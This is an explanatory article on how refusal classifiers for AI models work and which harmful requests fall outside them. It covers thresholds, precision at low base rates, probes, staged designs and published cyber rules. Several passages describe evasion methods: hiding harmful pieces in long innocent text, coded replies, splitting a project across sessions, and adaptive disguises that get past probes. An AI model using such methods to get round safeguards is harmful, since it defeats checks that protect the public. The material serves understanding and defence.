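# Refusal classifiers for AI models: what they cover and which requests fall outside

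## What a refusal classifier is and how it decides

A refusal classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model and blocks the ones its developer has decided the model should not answer. It reads the request, often together with the model's reply, and works separately from the model's own trained judgement. Developers use these classifiers mostly in areas where a capable model could help someone do serious damage, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.

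### One request from start to finish

Suppose somebody asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, how a certain virus enters a cell. Classifiers check this request, as they do every request to the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In the basic design, a classifier gives the text a score, which is roughly an estimate of the probability that the text falls under the developer's rules on forbidden content. If the score is above a threshold the developer set in advance, the system blocks the request; otherwise, the model starts writing.

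A classifier can check a reply while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that scores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the full reply will be harmful. The reply stops as soon as a score exceeds the threshold, but by then the user may have read several sentences. A software error can also delay the stop, as in one of the paper's trials, where participants received up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

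When a classifier blocks a request, the system can pass it to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. This is called fallback. Anthropic currently sends blocked Fable requests about biology to Claude Opus 5 and those about offensive hacking techniques to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. Programmers who use Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on themselves. Otherwise, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, they receive an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a label such as "bio" or "cyber". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system, in which classifiers rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of cyberattacks.

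Falling back to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for its cybersecurity checks, which are meant to keep users from the top models' most advanced abilities without blocking the whole subject.

Running an accurate classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often put a lighter one in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the lighter classifier refuses nothing itself, but sends flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier that makes the decision. The first stage can therefore err towards flagging, and in one version it passed on about 10% of traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a different second stage. A fast classifier checks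 only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner assigns the reply to one of a list of threat types and blocks it if that type is high-risk. A single score with a single threshold is therefore a simplified picture of how these systems work, but a useful one, because each of them has to draw a line between what it blocks and what it lets pass.

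### The classifier and the model's own refusals

In trained refusal, the model itself declines certain requests because its developers trained it to, so a model with no classifier attached will still often answer that it cannot help. News stories and even technical reports conflate this with refusal by a classifier, which is understandable because the two look alike to the user.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test that separates the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. The test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get content that a model's safeguards should block. Claude alone stopped 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to over 95%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so one can infer little from the 14% figure about how Claude treated plain requests.

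The layers also fail differently, partly because OpenAI trains its model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both. A classifier's verdict is usually yes or no, while a trained model can give a partial answer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, an earlier model, describes a training method meant to produce such answers, which give general information on a sensitive subject without the detail that would make it dangerous. OpenAI shows both possible outcomes with GPT-5.5 for a single request about a published software flaw. In one, the user sees a notice that the system has flagged the chat. In the other, the model declines in its own words and offers defensive help.

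It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a classifier or the model itself refused a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a classifier's block as carrying a machine-readable refusal mark, while the model's own refusal arrives as normal text. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide by Anthropic staff (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), describes both kinds as carrying the same mark, with only the category label showing that a classifier was responsible. Given this conflict between the company's own documents, a user who posts a screenshot of a refusal could understandably misidentify its source.

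OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect it in use, so those scores measure trained refusal only. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the guarded system and counted full blocks together with replies that merely failed to answer. That is a sensible way to measure what a user can get, but the total doesn't show how much was due to the classifier.

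### What the classifier reads

An input classifier evaluates what the model receives before it answers, while an output classifier evaluates only the reply. Sharma and colleagues used one of each. Later researchers at Anthropic found that this pairing can miss replies that seem harmless alone but are harmful when read with the request, because the output classifier doesn't have access to the request.

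Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone and then scores the reply together with the request, in batches of tokens. In their trials, testers found serious bypasses less than half as often per attempt as with the older pair. The new classifier used about 50% more compute, so they then added the first stage, which uses little. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that stage to a clerk who refers an odd case to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

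Some classifiers, called probes, read a model's internal activations instead of reading text directly. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes words, and a probe is a small formula that uses them to estimate whether something harmful is under way. Probes need almost no extra computing because the model has already produced the activations. Their use of the model's own workings makes them a little harder to distinguish from trained refusal, but a separate component with its own threshold still makes the decision. OpenAI applies classifiers of this kind to higher-risk uses. When one of them fires, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a second check decides whether to continue.

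"Input" also includes more than what a person types. Anthropic's checks on the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, material from connected services and the memory of earlier conversations. If a student asks for a summary of an attached paper, a sentence on page nine may trigger a block. Earlier messages are checked too, and Bricken and colleagues warn that resending a request produces another refusal because the offending text is still in the conversation. After a run of requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. OpenAI says a notice about these checks does not by itself mean that the user has broken its rules.

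### Three ways to count mistakes

A classifier can err by letting through a request it should block or by blocking one it should let through. Three fractions describe how often it errs. Below, "harmful" means "what the rules are meant to block".

Recall = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests

False-positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

Precision = harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

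Lowering the threshold blocks more of everything, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together, and a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. How much recall is lost when false positives are reduced depends on the classifier, and the loss can be very large. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a small language model to label text as safe or unsafe after reasoning about it. Averaged over nine test sets, it caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts at its ordinary threshold but wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones, which is more harmless requests than a company could refuse. When the researchers tightened the threshold to keep false positives to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. The same kind of model reached 40.0% recall at that false-positive rate when it answered without reasoning first.

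A developer may choose a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many refusals it can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how rare harmful requests are, so it can be low even when the other two look excellent. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. (This false-positive rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic.) On average, the classifier blocks 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its roughly 510 blocks are correct.

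Now let the developer lower the threshold until recall reaches 99%, and suppose that the false-positive rate rises to 2%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 2% |
| Harmful requests blocked, of 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 20,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The change stops about 0.4 more harmful requests and blocks about 19,500 more harmless ones.

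The general formula, with π for the share of all requests that are harmful, is

precision = (recall × π) ÷ (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

Blocks are therefore right at least half the time only if recall divided by the false-positive rate is at least (1 − π) ÷ π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent reoffending, treats this as a hard limit on any yes-or-no flag for a rare event. In the invented example, the ratio would have to reach 99,999. The first classifier's ratio is 1,900 and the second's is about 50. At 95% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000 harmless requests for half of the blocks to be correct.

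Most blocks are wrong because almost everybody is harmless, so a high share of wrong blocks doesn't show that the classifier is bad. Test results can mislead because many test sets, unlike real traffic, contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are harmful. Even those shares are at least a thousand times higher than the share in the example above.

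The same effect appears in a related kind of system, detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector ranked attacks above normal activity quite well. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its precision fell from 11.7% when the harmless cases were all plainly innocent to 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

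For refusal classifiers, this second finding may matter more to users than the first, because false positives are not spread evenly. If 10,000 of the million requests came from people doing legitimate security work, and all 500 mistaken blocks fell on them, the overall false positive rate would still be 0.05%, but the rate for this group would be 5%. Anthropic tells users of the Fable models to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, and advises professional biologists against using them for their research at present.

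### The safety margin

The lower threshold, in the right-hand column of the table, lets through an average of 0.1 harmful requests per million, compared with 0.5 for the higher one. If a single miss could contribute to a disaster, cutting misses by four fifths may justify a great deal of annoyance.

Developers make this choice on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the result a safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Only requests that look very clearly safe are allowed. For Fable 5, the company made the band wider than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users, and presented it as a tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. OpenAI gave a milder warning before releasing its Astra model, saying that the safeguards might flag legitimate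 activity by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In the invented example, the classifier blocks nearly 49,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is and how much a mistaken block hurts. Fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, because a user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses far less than one who gets none. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore justify a wider margin.

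Anthropic sees a further benefit against jailbreaks, since one that succeeds only slightly may reach no further than the margin and so yield material that was probably harmless anyway. This is reasonable, but the margin protects only against requests whose scores fall close to the line. If a disguise lowers a dangerous request's score to that of a cooking question, a somewhat lower threshold will not catch it.

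The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic uses it for these deliberate blocks, although the classifier is working as its developers intended. A published false-positive rate could include or exclude them, and the two figures might differ greatly.

### Outside the rules, or missed by the classifier

A harmful request can get an answer either because the rules were not written to block it, or because the rules cover it but the classifier gave it too low a score.

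OpenAI's two-stage system covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because its first stage passes on nothing else. The model's training or another safeguard has to stop a request for help with an unrelated fraud. A less obvious gap in the rules appears when a user splits a harmful project into steps that are each permitted. A classifier could judge every step correctly and still not help stop the project. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes people who spread such steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

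A miss is an error about a request that the rules cover. OpenAI tells its users that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. So if the classifier blocks one phrasing of a question and passes another that asks for the same thing for the same reason, at least one of those decisions was a mistake.

A better classifier or a lower threshold can fix a miss, but a gap in the rules closes only when someone rewrites them. Broader rules will usually block more legitimate work too. Recall counts only requests the rules cover, so a classifier could score 100% while letting through a whole class of dangerous requests that the rules leave out.

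## How written rules become a working classifier

A refusal classifier starts with rules written in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Its constitution for chemical weapons lists what the classifier should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals or making them in larger quantities, and what it should allow, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. In Anthropic's shorter example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

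Developers use the written rules to produce training examples, then train the classifier on those examples. The classifier does not use the rules directly when a request comes in, so a rule affects live requests only if the examples reflect it.

### From rules to examples

Sharma and colleagues published the method in 2025, and Anthropic's later classifiers build on it. The researchers started with a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be useful but not to refuse. They prompted it to write questions in every category of the constitution, and then harmful and harmless replies to each question. Another model removed accidental refusals.

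Next they varied the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. The changes aren't supposed to alter a text's meaning, so each example keeps its label. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones, including attacks that run over several turns. With more kinds of rewriting, the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. More training data and larger classifiers helped too.

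A classifier also needs harmless examples, or it may learn to block anything that mentions a chemical. Some came from the list of allowed content and others from contractors, since the researchers did not use customers' conversations. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and added more rewriting, and a system covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.7%. The team made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much the longer list contributed, but Sharma and colleagues call a list of allowed content essential for limiting wrong refusals.

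Gaps in coverage can begin at this stage. If the constitution omits a subject, nobody generates examples of it, and the classifier will block requests about it only if they happen to resemble something the constitution does list. The same thing happens if the constitution includes a subject but the helpful-only model never writes about some branch of it. That gap is harder to notice because the constitution looks complete.

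A test can omit the same dangerous subjects as the training examples. Sharma and colleagues tried their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreaks that used kinds of rewriting absent from the training examples. This was a fair test of new disguises, but all of the jailbreaks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions chosen in advance, so the result provides little evidence about dangerous subjects that the training examples missed.

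### Training on the examples

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small Claude model on these examples to make their input and output classifiers. The input classifier receives the whole request inside a template that describes the task, and the next word it predicts is its classification.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it must judge a reply that is still unfinished. In training, every part of a harmful reply carries the label "harmful", including a harmless opening sentence. Since the live system stops as soon as any score is too high, what matters in the end is the highest score the reply reaches. The researchers built this into training by gradually replacing each token's own score with the highest score so far:

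training score = (1 − ω) × score at this token + ω × highest score so far

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start could have made training unstable, because only one token in each reply would have affected what the classifier learned.

The final input and output classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The input classifier may provide most of the protection. On a sample of testers' prompts, adding an input classifier to an earlier version of the system cut successful attacks from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut them to 0.5%.

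### Reading the request and the reply together

Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of jailbreak that got past a pair of input and output classifiers. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent text, and the input classifier does not block it. The other gets the model to reply in wording that hides the subject, sometimes so well that only someone who has seen the request could tell what the reply means.

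Sharma and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code. But this works only if the classifier recognises the code before anyone has used it. If it fails, the output classifier receives a reply that looks harmless.

Attackers who use such disguises get worse answers, because the model has to work through the disguise. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. That difference is worrying because it suggests that somebody could find a third disguise that lowers the score less.

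The exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the request, closes much of this gap. Cunningham and colleagues made it without special training, by giving their ordinary input classifier the reply as well. This suggests that the older system missed harmful content only because it lacked context. However, the old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from using a better model to read the replies.

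Even an exchange classifier can judge only the text it receives. If it reads each conversation separately, it cannot connect the steps of a project that someone has spread over several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes better handling of context across conversations, and monitoring that covers more context for users OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and tests it on cases of self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The extra monitoring applies only to users OpenAI has already identified as high-risk, so it will not help with a careful person who has given no cause for suspicion.

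### A cheap first stage

The smaller classifier that Cunningham and colleagues put in front to save compute cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, which then had to read only about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, then on average

cost per exchange = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

About 77% of the compute goes to the first stage, because it processes everything. With a more efficient larger classifier, the staged arrangement used less than a fifth of the compute that the exchange classifier used alone.

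The saving creates another place to lose coverage. A harmful exchange that the first stage does not escalate never reaches the better classifier, so

recall of the whole system = share of harmful exchanges escalated × share of those that the second stage blocks.

If each stage catches 95% of what it should, the system catches about 90%. The second stage receives only what the first escalates, so the system's recall cannot exceed the first stage's.

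Developers therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues chose one at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own testing. That is sensible, but it guarantees little about kinds of attack the testers had not tried. A small model is also more likely than a large one to miss an unfamiliar attack, and the large model here checks only the exchanges that the small one flags.

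### Probes and their scores

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. At each token the probe calculates

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

and turns the result into a probability with

pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model and joined into one long list. Training sets w, which holds one weight for each activation, and the constant b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up and adds b. A large positive z means that the exchange is probably harmful.

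Such a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, uses about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

One odd word can easily skew the result of such a simple formula, so the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

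They also had to deal with replies that begin innocently. Suppose two replies share the same first paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight in training that depends on its smoothed score z̄ₜ:

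weight of token t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens in the exchange)

The constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. A token with a low score gets almost no weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply. A high score in a harmless reply gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

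The probe's training labels came from a larger classifier, which scored each exchange for harm. A probe trained this way may learn the larger classifier's mistakes. Labels taken directly from the synthetic examples gave similar results, but those examples have the gaps already described.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

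final z = 0.55 × probe's z + 0.45 × classifier's z

Suppose the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so a strong harmful signal from the probe can outweigh a mild harmless signal from the larger model. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier experiment, a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which attacks looked harmful than two separate classifiers did, and the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers tuned the weights in that experiment on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which usually makes a system look better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the tuning probably inflated the result only slightly.

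In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare the compute their four designs use, taking the older pair as 100%:

| Design | Compute used |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% |

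Anthropic puts the extra compute for the last design at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Comparing these percentages directly exaggerates the improvement because they have different bases. The 1% is relative to the compute for running Claude Opus 4.0, while the 23.7% is relative to that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needs less compute, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to Opus. The table uses a common base and still shows a cut of more than 95%.

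### When the harmful part is short and the prompt is long

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has much less control over a model's activations than over its words. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini, but the probes in the paper read only the prompt, so they cannot catch a harmful reply to an innocent request.

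They trained most of the probes on short prompts, since training on very long ones raised the cost 22-fold. Then they tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of these contained a harmful request in the middle of a great deal of ordinary code, and others were harmless throughout. The results depended heavily on how a probe turned thousands of token scores into a single number:

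| How the classifier reaches its verdict | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails because 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 make up only about 0.01% of it, too little to raise the score noticeably. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. Averaging over short windows and taking the highest window's score is a good compromise. The classifier had access to the whole prompt in all of these cases, so the probes that missed attacks did so because of how they combined the token scores,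 and tests on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

The probe with the ten-token window missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with older, publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports Anthropic's argument. But when another model wrote a new disguise for each attack, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic's probes also read replies and cover other subjects, so they may do better. Still, the claim that activations are hard to manipulate needs more evidence.

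Google's way of combining a probe with a larger model also differs from Anthropic's. It uses two thresholds:

- below the lower one, the system allows the request;
- above the higher one, it blocks the request;
- between them, it asks a Gemini model to decide.

If the probe gives a request a very high score, the system blocks it without checking it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the probe and Flash together made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. A harmful request still gets through unchecked if the probe gives it a very low score, as in Anthropic's system.

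Choosing how to weight a classifier's errors is a policy decision. In setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions. The first ratio is reasonable because attacks are rare. The second means that security professionals will bear most of the mistakes, although no written rule specified this.

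### Retraining for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic's recent classifiers use the same basic design with different training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company built the cybersecurity checks for Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. From this data, the classifiers had to learn to distinguish Anthropic's four categories of cyber work, which range from prohibited to benign.

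Anthropic weighted this data towards long agentic tasks, in which the model runs programs and takes many steps by itself, because it believes these are the tasks that make widespread abuse possible. This looks like a wise choice given Google's results with long prompts, but short questions now have less influence on training, so the classifier may judge them less accurately.

Training data built from known violations is realistic, but it can include only what somebody has already done or thought of. Developers add new attacks after those attacks have worked at least once. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a method that outside researchers had reported, and the new classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

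In biology, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed a classifier that blocked too much. The version released with Fable 5 stopped almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often.

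Rules of this kind are difficult to write because dangerous and useful work can look the same. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A rule against isolating toxins would block that work, but a poisoner could exploit an exception for drug development by disguising a request as drug research. Anthropic decided to keep sending professional drug development to the weaker model for now, and wrote its exceptions mainly for health questions, education and clinical work. The announcement says that coverage "generally" survived the rewrite, but gives no figures for harmful requests missed before and after the change.

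### Topic filters and models that read the policy

The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage check only identifies a request's topic, while the first stage of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built looks for signs of a jailbreak. Identifying the topic is easier, and the topic stays the same when OpenAI revises its rules about what is allowed within it. However, the check misses harmful requests that don't appear to be about the relevant topic, because they never reach the reasoning model in the second stage.

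The two companies' designs are growing more alike. The probe for Fable 5.1 escalates anything it identifies as related to cybersecurity, so it is a topic filter too. OpenAI added activation-reading classifiers to its cyber safeguards with GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra.

A guard model can also apply written rules directly, without first turning them into training examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run, takes a written policy as part of its input and judges a text against it. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy, and the change applies to the next request. The policy can cover a case even if nobody generated an example of it. But the model has to interpret the rule correctly each time, and any subject the policy omits remains unprotected.

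Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to act as a classifier. They tested one version of it with reasoning and another with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less, although they were built from a smaller model. These comparisons date from early 2025 and used models far weaker than today's.

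Kramár and colleagues reached a more favourable result a year later. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a fixed set of instructions, had the lowest weighted error rates in the main comparison, at 2.0% and 2.2%. The probe with the ten-token window had a rate of 2.6% but cost over 10,000 times less to run. The instructions seem to have mattered less than the model. Eight alternative versions brought no significant improvement, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the same instructions, missed 55% of the attacks in very long prompts.

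A capable model prompted with the written policy classifies well but is too expensive to run on all traffic. It is most useful behind a cheaper first stage, although it can't catch anything that stage fails to escalate.

### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

All of this assumes that the classifier is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker.

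A setting meant only for internal use turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging for 133 million exchanges. The classifiers blocked nothing in those exchanges, regardless of what rules the constitution contained or how well they had learned them. Because there were no logs, anyone who wanted to know what they would have blocked had to go back to the raw transcripts.

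## What developers' published rules cover and leave out

Developers publish some of the rules behind their refusal classifiers, mostly in help pages, announcements and system cards. These documents are good evidence of which requests a developer wants to block, but much weaker evidence of what will happen to a particular request. Anthropic says its list for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers describes intended behaviour, and warns that the classifiers may change as the company learns from their use.

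A classifier's rules also differ from the terms that users accept. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy. A classifier may also have no rule about something the terms forbid.

### Four tiers of cybersecurity work

Anthropic's cybersecurity list is unusually detailed. It sorts requests into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to do |
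|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security); writing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
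| Benign | Fixing a known flaw; studying logs after an attack | Allow it, apart from some mistaken blocks |

The order depends mainly on how much a kind of help benefits attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is very useful to an extortionist but almost useless to someone protecting a hospital's computers. Help with fixing a known flaw benefits the hospital without helping the extortionist.

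This comparison does not explain the whole list, though. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software. It still places these techniques in the top tier because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

Whether high-risk work is acceptable depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network may need the same help as a thief. The classifier cannot verify the tester's claim to have a contract, so Anthropic blocks both requests.

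Some closely related tasks are at opposite ends of the list. Anthropic counts reverse engineering malware (working out what a malicious program does) as benign, but modifying or debugging malware as prohibited. Suppose an analyst asks Fable 5 to explain a captured sample, then asks for help altering it to run in a test environment. Read literally, the rules allow her first request and prohibit her second, so a classifier that applied them perfectly could still stop an ordinary investigation halfway through.

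The low-risk tier is the hardest to predict. Anthropic doesn't find this work very worrying and expects to allow many such requests, but much of it falls within the safety margin. A user can't tell from the list whether a particular scan will be allowed.

### What the cyber rules leave out

Anthropic also names activities that overlap with cybersecurity but fall outside these classifiers' scope:

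- fraud and scams, including manipulating people without using malware;
- cheating in games and modifying them;
- solving captchas, scraping websites, evading bot detection and automating purchases;
- general financial and cryptocurrency crime, including theft from digital wallets.

Separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope activities, and Anthropic considers others harmless. The list doesn't show which are which, so an activity's presence on it doesn't mean the activity is allowed.

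The cyber rules place an email that tricks an employee into opening malware in the prohibited tier, but they don't cover an email that tricks the employee into paying a false invoice. The second email is classed as fraud, although the employer may lose just as much money. So if Fable 5 writes the invoice email, that does not count as an error by the cyber classifier.

### A rule that depends on other models

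Anthropic has a separate rule for finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and let it find the rest. It calls the blocked kind "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, where uplift means the ability a person gains beyond what they already had.

Let F be the set of vulnerabilities that Fable 5 can find, and Aₜ the set that other widely available models can find at time t. The rule covers

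F \ Aₜ,

the vulnerabilities that are in F but not in Aₜ. Suppose Fable 5 can find 40 flaws in some program and other models can find 30 of them. The rule covers the remaining 10. If a rival then releases a model that finds 8 of those 10, the rule covers only 2, although Anthropic has changed neither Fable 5 nor a word of its policy. A stronger Fable model would enlarge F and with it the coverage.

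Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity would have rated a jailbreak as serious if someone had used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. A jailbreak used to find it today rates zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Google (2023) used similar reasoning when deciding which reports about its AI products to reward. It excluded harm that people could already do with other tools, such as finding flaws in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find.

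A good argument for this kind of rule is that blocking a request provides little protection if an attacker can get the same result from another model, but it still takes a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic adds that security experts have long believed that defenders gain more than attackers when somebody finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly.

The rule is hard to apply, however. A user who asks a model to check some code doesn't know what flaws it contains, let alone which other models could find them. The classifier doesn't have that information when the request arrives either. Even after Fable 5 has found a flaw, the classifier would have to predict how GPT-5.5 would have done on the same code.

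It is also unclear what should count as "available". Anthropic's rule is about what other models can do, not whether their safeguards would let a user do it. If two developers both adopt the rule, each could cite the other's model as a reason to relax its own safeguards, even if both models refuse the request. A developer's own releases can count as well. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that less capable models could find the flaws in question, citing its own Claude Opus 4.8 as one example.

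### Source code and compiled binaries

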